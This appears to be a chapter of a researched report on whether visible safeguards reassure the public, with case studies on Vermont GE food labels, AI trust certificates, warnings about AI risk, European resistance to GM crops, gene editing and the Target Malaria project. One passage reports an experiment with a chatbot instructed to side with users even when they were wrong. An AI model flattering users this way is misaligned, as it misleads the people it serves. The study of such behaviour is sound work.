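The main evidence that visible precautions reassure people comes from real shops. Vermont began to require labels on genetically engineered food on 1 July 2016, and no other state's labelling law ever took effect. A federal law replaced Vermont's after 27 days, according to Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food*, but labels stayed on packages for months.

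Many scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels on genetically engineered food. A common worry, which the economist Jayson Lusk had shared, was that shoppers would take the labels as warnings. But *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that Vermont's labels reduced opposition to such food by 19%. Because the labels informed shoppers without making the food any safer, Vermont is a test of information and choice rather than of a measure that reduces harm.

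The study used 7,871 survey responses and a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes rather than levels. Telephone surveys measured opposition in Vermont on a scale from 1 to 5, three times before the labels appeared and twice afterwards. Online surveys measured concern in the rest of the country at the same times. Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 to 3.62 after the labels appeared, a drop of 0.24 before rounding, while average concern elsewhere rose by 0.04. If opposition in Vermont would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the labels lowered it by 0.28 points.

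That is a fall of about 7%. The 19% figure comes from a calculation that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to have different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and if we assume it would have kept rising without them, the estimated effect of the labels is a fall of 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk divided this by the score after labelling to get 19%. Dividing it by the score they expected without labels gives 16%. These percentages describe changes in the average score, not in the number of opponents.

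The separate surveys make even the smaller estimate look fragile:

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

The difference was unusually large just before the labels and unusually small just after them. By March 2017 it was almost the same as it had been three years earlier. The labels may have had an effect that soon faded, or two of the surveys may have been unusual for some other reason.

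Vermonters and people elsewhere also answered different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of genetically modified organisms in the food supply, while the others said how concerned they were that genetically modified food would be a health hazard in what they ate over the next two weeks. The method removes any constant difference between the questions, such as one tending to get higher scores, but it can't correct for news that affects the two sets of answers differently. For example, when the federal labelling law passed in July 2016, people all over the country might have become less opposed to modified food in principle while remaining just as concerned about eating it in the next two weeks. Only the Vermont survey would have picked up that change, so it would have been wrongly counted as an effect of Vermont's labels.

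The study is still decent evidence against a strong warning effect, because opposition in Vermont was no higher in March 2017 than in March 2014. It is weaker evidence that the labels reduced opposition. If they did, Kolodinsky and Lusk think it may be because the labels gave people a greater sense of control or more trust, but they can't tell which from their data. Lusk has also suggested that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be acceptable.

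The contrast with the phone experiments fits the conditions set out earlier. Vermonters had been arguing about genetically modified food for years, so the label revealed no new danger, and it let them choose whether to buy the food. The Innsbruck texts gave readers no way to protect themselves. But reading about radiation in an experiment differs from buying labelled food in many other ways, so the contrast alone can't confirm this explanation.

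### Certificates and warnings for AI

The phone texts described both a possible danger and a measure against it. Recent experiments on AI come closer to testing the two separately. Some show people a certificate that an outside body has checked a system, while others show them only a warning about what might go wrong.

Certificates raised trust in all three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). The experiments had 128, 232 and 846 participants, and the largest sample was chosen to represent the British population. Participants read about an imaginary AI system that evaluated job applications or, in some versions of the largest experiment, recommended music. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label and read that a panel of experts had checked the system. In the largest experiment, the label raised trust by about 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale and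 willingness to use the system by about half a point, with similar effects for job applications and music. A label that listed the requirements for trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one in the experiment that compared them.

This rise in trust is three or four times as large as the average rise in worry in the phone experiments, but the conditions were very favourable. Participants had no reason to doubt the experts, and nobody asked who had paid the experts. In the largest experiment, everyone read that some AI systems had earned a certificate, and the comparison group then read that their system had not. Part of the difference in trust may therefore come from suspicion of the uncertified system rather than confidence in the certified one.

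People who had seen a certified system also trusted an uncertified one less. Certification could therefore help a careful firm separate its reputation from the rest of the industry's. Japan's undamaged reactors were closed after Fukushima because they shared the industry's reputation. But certification could also make people more suspicious of the other firms, which would hurt the careful firm too if lawmakers then restricted every firm.

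Not every study finds that certificates work. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect. The paper also describes the idea of a "trust tipping point", above which labels add no trust because the system already seems trustworthy enough.

Warnings have had smaller effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But the warning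 did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the conflict. In a smaller experiment with 378 responses, *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that trust in the advice people read stayed high, averaging 3.94 out of 5, whatever disclaimer came with it.

These experiments measure whether people would trust or use a product, not whether they would vote to restrict it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in which people in seven countries judged AI policies with different combinations of features. They generally preferred safety to innovation, and public regulation to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. A voluntary certificate might therefore persuade someone to use a product but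 still leave them wanting public regulation.

### Whether warnings fed the AI backlash

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker argued on social media and on the *All-In* podcast that Dario Amodei's warnings about AI had helped cause the backlash against it. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026), Baker added that Amodei had "lost the argument" on regulation and should speak more positively about his own industry. Amodei replied that he had given about equal weight to risks and benefits. He agreed that the public's low opinion of AI was a big problem, but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He said ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and always suspect that these institutions are planning a new way to take advantage of them. He also rejected what he saw as Baker's "false choice" between spreading AI widely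 without regulation and using regulation to keep it in a few companies' hands.

Some evidence supports Baker's view that warnings change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. So the warning had the most effect on people who hadn't heard it before. But the audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, and an evening about extinction is a much stronger warning than a chief executive's remark in the news.

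Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. This supports Baker's advice about tone, at least in the short run, although the messages were about the environment, not the dangers Amodei describes.

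Amodei's explanation also has some support. According to *Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* (2025), Americans who trusted AI companies more in a 2023 survey were less inclined to support restrictions. This is only a correlation, and people may distrust the companies because they already fear the technology. The survey fits only part of what Amodei said, because people who trusted the government more favoured regulation more. Distrust of companies could therefore explain a demand for restrictions much better than distrust of government could.

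Baker and Amodei could both be right. Someone who distrusts AI companies may believe a company that calls its own product dangerous, since it seems to have no reason to make this up, but doubt the same company's description of its safeguards. Distrust would then make the warnings more damaging. An experiment could test this by giving each participant a warning, a description of a safeguard, both or neither, and then asking whether they wanted AI restricted.

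Baker's side can also point to the airlines, which kept safety out of their advertising. Gioino recounts that they moved the subject to the compulsory briefing before take-off, and later turned the briefing into short films and songs. Everyone already knows that planes can crash, so an advertisement about maintenance reveals no new danger. If airlines were right to avoid such advertisements, merely reminding customers of the danger must put them off. But the airlines' unwritten rules are only evidence of what advertisers believed about how passengers would react.

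In the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am broke the airline industry's taboo on advertising safety with a campaign to reassure passengers about its safety and security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. A company has more to explain after a security failure if it has advertised its security.

Amodei would find the airlines' approach harder to follow, because he is trying to persuade lawmakers as well as customers. An AI company can test its models and publish the results without talking about catastrophe, but it can hardly ask for a law against a danger without describing it.

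## Genetically modified crops

In the early 1980s, scientists learned to insert genes from other species into plants. Most of the crops that followed survive a particular weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Farmers in North and South America grow them on an enormous scale, while farmers in the European Union grow hardly any. The technology has never caused a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and the many scientific bodies that have reviewed the approved crops agree that they are safe to eat. Because no disaster prompted Europe's restrictions, a safeguard could have prevented them only by reassuring people.

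### Monsanto asks for rules

In late 1986, four executives of Monsanto, the American company that led the field, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked the government to regulate genetically modified food. The request was odd because the Reagan administration was cutting regulation in other industries and Monsanto had no such food to sell. The executives believed that federal rules would reassure a public that was growing nervous about the science. They feared that without rules, wary consumers could ruin the industry's multibillion-dollar investment. This account comes from *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), which draws on company records and interviews.

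The visit was part of a longer campaign. At an early meeting, William Ruckelshaus, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. Monsanto's executives overcame such doubts only by warning that Congress might hold hearings about crops that make their own pesticides.

Earle Harbison, Monsanto's president, expected to spend at least a decade winning people over. A draft plan from October 1986 proposed recruiting environmental and consumer groups as regular advisers. The executives were confident that the food was safe, but thought people could reasonably worry about allergies, unknown toxins and effects on the environment.

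The company then undermined this plan with its choice of first product, a growth hormone that makes cows give more milk. Some executives objected strongly that tampering with something children drink would cause an outcry, but the cow hormone was closer to ready than the alternative, a hormone for pigs. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner who had spent years fighting biotechnology, allied with family farmers who feared lower milk prices. Some supermarket chains shunned the hormone, and several dairy states moved to ban it.

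In 1987 another company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, sprayed modified bacteria on strawberry and potato plants in two Californian cities to protect them from frost. Its scientists wore the protective suits and respirators that regulations required. Photographs of the scientists in this gear were seen around the world and caused widespread alarm. Most viewers had never heard of the bacteria and had no such protection themselves.

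In the early 1990s Harbison retired from Monsanto, and Robert Shapiro, head of its agricultural division since 1990, took charge of biotechnology. The new managers thought science had disproved the safety worries. Shapiro dropped the slow consultations and used the company's influence in Washington to get its products to market quickly. He later admitted that Monsanto had treated the matter as purely scientific and had not listened well to people with ethical, cultural or economic objections.

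Much of this account comes from former executives whose strategy Shapiro abandoned, and they have an obvious reason to think it would have worked. The strategy wasn't clearly working in Europe, where resistance was so strong that Harbison himself had begun to shift the company's attention towards Asia and Africa.

### What the American rules required

The US government set out its approach in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which it drafted in 1984 and completed in June 1986. *Risk and Regulation* (Marden, 2003) identifies three principles behind the framework. Regulators would judge the finished product rather than the method used to make it, act only on scientifically verifiable risks, and use existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would check whether a modified crop was safe to eat, the Department of Agriculture whether it was safe to grow, and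 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether it was safe for the environment.

Companies and lawyers could see this safeguard, but shoppers were unlikely to notice it. Marden finds very little public discussion of modified food in the United States during the 1980s and early 1990s.

The framework left open how the FDA would treat the new foods. Under American law, a company that wants to add a new substance to food must submit a petition with extensive toxicity and feeding studies, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. In May 1992 the FDA announced that it would presume most modified foods were exempt. Companies would decide which tests to run and could consult the agency before selling the foods. The FDA also ruled out compulsory labels, saying they might mislead shoppers by suggesting a reason for concern.

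The decision made approval much cheaper. Marden writes that everyone involved understood that the choice between a full petition and an exemption would strongly affect the cost of bringing a modified food to market. The new policy was more lenient than the FDA's usual practice. A company that altered an ordinary ingredient had to show that the ingredient was still safe, and the agency had never issued a blanket presumption of safety, even for new hybrids of fruit and vegetables.

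Several of the FDA's own scientists objected. The microbiologist Louis Pribyl wrote that industry had no data to support its claim that the new methods had no worrying unintended effects. Three toxicologists wanted limited testing. One internal document discussed how to "avoid the appearance of complete industry self-regulation" while sparing companies unnecessary procedures.

Voluntary and compulsory testing turned out to differ little in practice. When the FDA proposed in January 2001 to make companies submit certain safety information, even supporters expected little change, because every company was already submitting it. But shoppers could not know this, and opponents could truthfully say that no law required the tests. A voluntary measure that everybody follows may reduce harm as much as a compulsory one but reassure people far less.

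Rifkin called the 1992 policy "the turning point". He immediately began a campaign for a worldwide moratorium and told activists abroad that Americans would be eating the new foods without tests or labels. Small farming, consumer and animal rights groups in more than 30 countries supported him. He later said that if the FDA had required tests and labels, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition."

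Rifkin's opinion is useful but not decisive, because he had wanted to stop the technology long before 1992 and would presumably have opposed it under stricter rules too. Donations from environmental foundations are better evidence that the policy made a difference. In late 1998, campaigners told hundreds of these foundations that the government was letting companies regulate themselves, and Eichenwald and colleagues report that the foundations then gave several million dollars out of concern over the policy.

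The American public hardly reacted at first. Support for genetically modified food was as high as 73% in 1995 (Mohorčich, 2018, *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*). The policy gave campaigners an argument that worked much better abroad.

### A labelled purée and unlabelled soybeans

British authorities approved a purée made from genetically modified tomatoes and an ingredient made from modified soybeans in February 1995, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament. The purée's manufacturer labelled it from the start, but labels on foods containing the soya became compulsory only in September 1998.

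The British company Zeneca made a purée from tomatoes genetically modified to rot more slowly. It went on sale in February 1996 in 100 Sainsbury's stores and some branches of Safeway. Labels on the cans stated that the tomatoes were genetically modified and that this reduced waste, and shops sold an ordinary purée alongside, as Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* reported. Shoppers could also pick up a leaflet about the technology. For 29p they got 170 grams of the modified purée or 142 grams of the ordinary one.

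By July 1998, shops had sold 1.6 million cans of the tomato purée. It had taken half the market at the two chains that stocked it, according to The Independent's *Experts approve genetically altered tomatoes*. In *A puree genius at his work* (Goddard, 1998), Don Grierson, the biologist whose research led to the purée, attributes its success to the label. He saw labelling as a matter of people's right to know, not of safety.

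Monsanto designed its genetically modified soybeans to survive Roundup, its own weedkiller. They made up less than 2% of the American crop in 1996, but American exporters shipped them unlabelled and mixed with ordinary beans. Soya goes into bread, margarine, chocolate and hundreds of other foods, so shoppers who wanted to avoid the new beans had no practical way to do so.

Ibrahim (1996), in *Genetic Soybeans From the U.S. Alarm Europeans*, described the arrival of the first shipload of the soybeans in Hamburg that November, which Greenpeace tried to obstruct with a barge. Unilever and Nestlé's German companies had promised not to use the beans. Supermarkets including Sainsbury's, Tesco and Safeway wanted American producers to separate and label them. A Monsanto spokeswoman expected the controversy to die down as consumers learned more. Henrik Kroner, head of a European association of retailers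 and traders, told American exporters that they might "trigger a lasting reaction", and that if they had to ship the beans, they should separate and label them.

Kroner's warning proved correct, but his advice would have been expensive to follow. Farmers would have had to grow modified beans in separate fields, and everyone after them would have had to harvest, store and ship those beans separately. Still, separation would probably have been cheapest in 1996, when so few American beans were modified.

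Zeneca's success with the purée and Monsanto's trouble with the soybeans seem to favour labels. Sainsbury's and Safeway sold the labelled purée but asked for the unlabelled soybeans to be kept separate, although the same authorities had approved both. The purée's sales grew in the months after March 1996, when a food scandal badly damaged trust in British officials. In the United States, the Flavr Savr tomato of 1994 came with a label, a leaflet and a telephone number for questions, and it too sold well. It failed because its maker couldn't produce and transport it cheaply.

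But the purée differed in more than its label. It came from a British company, it was a single product that shoppers could easily avoid, and it was good value. Quaife interviewed people involved in the launch for *Big brother doesn't understand you* and concluded that the sales figures greatly exaggerated public acceptance. One supermarket manager had put the purée in shops with many students, who look for low prices and will try new things. Another admitted that it would have failed if a few people had not pressed the supplier to cut the price by two pence. Lancaster University researchers found at the time that some shoppers disliked the technology but felt it was unstoppable, so some people may have bought the purée without approving of it.

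One manager told Quaife that customers had no concerns about genetic engineering until someone asked them. The company took this as a reason not to ask. But this also meant that high sales were a poor guide to how people would react once campaigners and newspapers raised the subject.

The purée was labelled, but Sainsbury's removed modified foods from its range in 1999, according to its archive's note on *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996). Zeneca had done what its critics wanted and still lost its market because of a backlash mainly against other companies' products. The owner of the Onagawa nuclear plant had the same experience after Fukushima, when Japan shut the undamaged plant along with the rest.

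### How Europe stopped approving crops

In March 1996, a month after the purée's launch, the British health secretary announced a possible link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. He added that the risk from eating beef was by then probably extremely small, but many people no longer believed official assurances about food. Quemada (2022), in *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, also cites an earlier scandal, in which blood transfusions had infected patients with HIV in several countries and courts had convicted some of the officials responsible. The soybeans reached Europe eight months after the beef announcement, and officials gave assurances about them too.

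Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food rose in every European country surveyed. It went from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece, but only from 22% to 25% in the Netherlands. In Austria it started at 69% and barely changed.

Shops acted before most governments. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, called Monsanto "irresponsible" in 1996, as Arthur reported that year. In 1998 the chain announced that its own-brand foods would contain no modified ingredients from 1 May. Almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in Europe then did the same, according to Mohorčich. Each business in a food supply chain depends on the one that buys from it, so pressure on the shops passed back to manufacturers, grain traders and farmers. Campaigners had to persuade only a few dozen retailers, who had little to lose by switching to unmodified soya.

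Governments began to block modified crops that the EU had approved. European law had required approval before sale since 1990, and the EU approved nine crops between 1994 and 1998. In February 1997 Austria banned an approved maize, and the European Commission, which was supposed to enforce the rules, declined to challenge the ban. *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (2006), published by USTR, the American trade office that was fighting these decisions, lists similar bans in France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg by 2000.

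In October 1998, the EU stopped approving modified crops. The following June, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until better rules were in place.

The halt on approvals continued even as safeguards became stronger, and some governments kept asking for more. In 2000, environment ministers wanted it to last at least until the Commission had proposed rules for labelling modified foods and tracing their ingredients. The Commission proposed them in July 2001 and promised the Americans that approvals would restart within weeks. Eight countries then insisted that the rules be in force first. A stricter approval law took effect in October 2002, but two months later Denmark wanted to wait for a law on who would pay for environmental damage. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said she had stopped guessing when the halt would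 end, because some governments opposed the crops and would always "try to find another obstacle."

New EU laws on approval, labelling and tracing took effect in 2004, and approvals slowly resumed. But in June 2005 national ministers refused to make several countries lift their bans, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. A later directive let every member state ban cultivation. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (Mallinson, 2018) reports that around 20 countries had done so by 2017, counting Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland separately. Europe now had some of the strictest and most visible safeguards in the world for these crops, but they came after public opinion had hardened against the crops and did little to change it.

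### StarLink: a real failure with a smaller effect

The United States had its own scare in 2000, when StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had classified as unfit for people to eat, turned up in Kraft taco shells. The discovery led to a widespread recall and, in the view of Eichenwald and colleagues, seriously damaged the idea that the industry could regulate itself.

The safeguard in this case restricted how people could use the crop. It could work only if farmers, grain stores and mills kept one kind of maize separate from all the others, and they failed to do so. European supermarkets had wanted the same separation for soybeans in 1996. The StarLink case suggests that this would have been difficult as well as costly, and that a mistake in a shipment labelled "unmodified" could have caused another scandal.

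Several American companies became more cautious around this time. Frito-Lay and Gerber said they would avoid certain modified ingredients, and the grain companies Archer Daniels Midland and Cargill asked farmers to keep modified crops separate. But no general ban followed, and the area planted with modified crops worldwide rose from 44 million hectares in 2000 to 59 million in 2002. In one series of American polls, 51% of people in 1999 said they would be more likely to buy food from insect-resistant crops, compared with 58% in 2001 and 54% in 2002. The United States restricted the technology much less than Europe did, even though a safeguard had visibly failed in the United States and Europe had seen no comparable failure.

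### How much Europe gave up

The halt had little effect on growth elsewhere. The figures for planted area below come from Mohorčich, except the last, which comes from Quemada.

| Year | Modified crops worldwide, million hectares | Events in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 | First modified soybeans arrive |
| 1998 | 27.8 | Approvals stop |
| 2004 | 81.0 | New rules on approval, labelling and tracing |
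| 2010 | 148.0 | EU approves a modified potato, later withdrawn from sale |
| 2016 | 185.1 | Spain grows roughly 0.1 million hectares |
| 2018 | 192 | Only Spain and Portugal still grow a modified crop |

By 2020, modified varieties covered more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States. In Europe, farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize. According to Quemada, the EU has ever authorised eleven modified plants for growing, including seven carnations.

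These numbers make the restriction look more complete than it is. The EU imports large amounts of modified soya and maize for animal feed, so Europeans eat meat and dairy products that depend on the technology. They have mainly kept it out of their own fields and off food labels.

Spanish and Portuguese farmers earned an extra €285 million from modified maize over 21 years, or about €170 for each hectare planted. One study that Quemada cites estimates that growing modified crops more widely would have cut the greenhouse gas emissions of European agriculture by 7.5%. American maize growers claimed in the early 2000s that they were losing more than $200 million a year in European sales.

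European policy also hurt people who had no say in it. During a food crisis in 2002, several governments in southern Africa refused modified maize from the United States, partly because they feared that Europe would stop buying their own crops if the maize contaminated them. Quemada also reports estimates that Benin, Niger and Nigeria lost $64 million in benefits from a one-year delay to an insect-resistant cowpea.

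The halt began 28 years ago, and its effects on farming continue. At the 5% discount rate in the first section's model, a restriction of that length destroys 75% as much value as a permanent one. A safeguard in the early 1990s that clearly reduced the chance of this outcome would have justified a delay of several years.

### Why Europe and not the United States?

Weak safeguards cannot explain most of the difference, because the reaction was stronger in Europe, where the rules were stricter. Europe already required approval before sale when the soybeans arrived, and both European and American regulators had approved them. Many Europeans were also hostile before they had seen any product. In Austria, 69% of people were opposed in 1996, and a stricter FDA policy would hardly have changed their minds.

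The lack of labels is a better explanation than the lack of tests. Surveys in the 1990s found that 85% to 90% of European consumers wanted modified food labelled. Unilever thought the soybeans were safe but let its national companies refuse them because customers didn't want them. Thomas Urban, a retired chief executive of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, thought Monsanto should have insisted on labels because its real client was the person eating the food.

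Yet a label might only have helped Europeans refuse the soybeans sooner. Supermarkets could sell labelled soya after September 1998, but they removed it instead. Mohorčich notes that people in places with compulsory labels tend to be more critical of the technology, though places that were already critical are also more likely to demand labels. Opposition appeared to fall after Vermont labelled its food, but the crops were long established there. I can't conclude from the evidence that labelled soya would have found a European market in 1996. Beans kept separate and labelled would probably have sold poorly in several countries. But nobody could have complained of having no choice, and supermarkets would have had less reason to remove every modified ingredient from their shelves.

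The crops were easy to reject everywhere because they offered consumers no benefit. A bean that survives weedkiller helps farmers and the company that sells the weedkiller, but shoppers notice no difference. Modified bacteria that make insulin, which patients need, met far less resistance. The lack of consumer benefit can't explain why Europeans rejected foods that Americans ate, since Americans gained no more from them. A developer could have launched a product that people wanted, but that would have been a commercial choice rather than a safety measure.

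Distrust from other scandals would explain the timing well, since opposition rose steeply in many countries just after the mad cow announcement. It explains the differences between countries less well, because opposition rose by about 20 percentage points in Britain, the centre of the crisis, compared with 30 in Greece. Americans also had little faith in their regulators. In a 1987 survey, 63% said they would believe a national environmental group over a federal agency if the two disagreed about the risk of a modified organism, while 26% would believe the agency. Distrust may therefore do little harm until something draws people's attention to the subject. Biotechnology companies could not have prevented mad cow disease, but a company that knew how little people trusted official assurances had a good reason not to rely on them.

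Market structure and political institutions help explain how dislike turned into restriction. European supermarkets sold many foods under their own names and were held responsible for the ingredients. National governments could impose bans that the European Commission would not challenge, and a few governments could block approvals for the whole EU. Marden also mentions the suggestion that proportional representation gave opponents of the technology a voice in European governments that they lacked in the United States.

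The same commercial pressure affected modified foods in the United States that shoppers could easily picture. Restaurant and catering chains worried about campaigns against modified french fries, and farmers stopped growing modified potatoes. Soybean oil and maize syrup, which shoppers don't see in processed food, faced no such pressure. Many Americans dislike the technology too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops* reports that 46% say they actively avoid modified ingredients, and that sales of food labelled as unmodified rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. But without retailers or governments willing to act on it, this dislike mostly affected only what individuals bought.

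Trade interests probably hardened both sides' positions. American exporters had sales to protect, and cheap American produce threatened the smaller-scale, less intensive farming that many Europeans wanted to keep. American officials made things worse by publicly dismissing European consumers as ignorant of the science. But protectionism poorly explains how the dispute began, because European companies such as Zeneca and Hoechst had invested heavily in modified crops, and the maize that Austria banned in 1997 belonged to Novartis, a Swiss company.

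Scandals, powerful retailers and national vetoes explain more of the difference than any safeguard does. Early action by developers could have removed one real grievance, the lack of choice, and weakened Rifkin's argument that nobody had to test the food. It could also have kept supermarkets as allies, since in 1996 they were asking for modified crops to be separated and labelled, not yet for a ban. The result might have been a smaller market and a few national bans instead of a halt across the EU. Early action would probably have changed very little in countries such as Austria.

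### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving any gene from another species. Its best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. Developers hoped the public would treat edited plants as something new, but Europe regulated them under rules written for older methods of genetic modification.

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that divides plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once authorities verify that they qualify. Plants with larger or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the old rules. The regulation applies two years after it enters into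 force, so the lighter treatment cannot begin before mid-2028.

The EU has thus moved towards the American principle of 1986, under which regulators judge a plant by its characteristics, not by how it was made. But plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot enter the more lightly regulated category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Farmers elsewhere grow these two traits more widely than any others, and Europeans have fought over them since 1996. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that organic farming and patents remain contentious, and that Europe still has no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms.

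ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the regulation, which ended more than eight years of negotiation. Farming bodies can therefore push to loosen rules as well as to keep them. Critics objected, and the headline of EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accuses lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers, breeders and the food sector.

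The argument over consumers' rights and gene-edited crops resembles the earlier one over modified soybeans. If authorities treat an edited plant as conventional, shoppers may again be unable to tell which foods contain it. A 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology warned that American developers were repeating the mistakes of the 1990s. They were inventing friendlier names such as "precision breeding", and the Department of Agriculture had quietly decided that several edited crops needed no review. A 2016 federal law required labels on modified food, but the department's draft rules would have exempted many edited plants and let companies use a scannable code or a cheerful symbol instead of words.

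The article predicted another round of public opposition. So far, European law has instead become more favorable to edited crops. That is encouraging for developers, but the soybeans also had official approval on both sides of the Atlantic before they reached the shops. The prediction will be tested when edited food goes on sale in Europe.

### Target Malaria

Target Malaria, a non-profit research group with support from the Gates Foundation, did much of what Monsanto's critics recommend. It hopes to eventually fight malaria with a gene drive, a technique that makes a chosen gene spread quickly through a wild population. The group had worked since 2012 in Burkina Faso, where malaria kills nearly 30,000 people a year. It began with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive, and had already released modified mosquitoes there once, as *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically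 modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes.

For its next step, the group obtained a biosafety permit, an environmental permit, approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages at the field sites. On 11 August 2025 it released about 16,000 male mosquitoes, modified to father almost only sons, in the village of Souroukoudingan.

A week later police raided the research institute that ran the project. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, reports that they sealed offices and laboratories and searched scientists in case they were carrying mosquitoes in their pockets. Target Malaria says the research ministry announced on 22 August that it had ended all the project's activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes still in the laboratory, and the government sprayed the village with insecticide.

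The ministry's announcement gave no clear reason for the decision, according to *Burkina* (Patinvoh, 2025). Kupferschmidt reports that a disinformation campaign preceded the raid and that the government cited a lack of public support. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* notes that a national coalition that monitors biotechnology had also strongly criticised the release. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* describes the decision as part of the military government's hardening attitude to foreign-funded organisations, and mentions concerns about national sovereignty.

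If sovereignty was the main concern, more safety testing would not have helped. Regulators and the villagers living near the mosquitoes could see the project's safeguards, but the opposition was national and partly about who funded the project. Three years earlier, Quemada had recommended that African governments and regional bodies help fund gene-drive research, so that the research would reflect their interests as well as those of foreign donors. African funding might have made the project harder to portray as a foreign scheme, although a government that wanted a dispute with Western organisations could still have found other grounds for one.

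Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* that the halt also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes. The villagers who had agreed to the release had no power to keep the project going.

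## Limits set early by scientists and governments: recombinant DNA, embryo research and nanotechnology

Modified crops and mosquitoes depend on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genes from different organisms that biologists developed in the early 1970s. Those biologists paused some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed, then worked under rules that scientists had largely written. Congress never passed a law restricting the research, which grew into a large industry. Hurlbut (2025) notes in *Taking responsibility* that people still hold this up as a model. British embryo research and nanotechnology also had early limits and avoided a general ban, but what those limits achieved is less clear.

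### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and he urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

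Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

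In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They voted to let most of the research proceed, as long as the precautions matched the estimated risk. Their summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), describes four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They still deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

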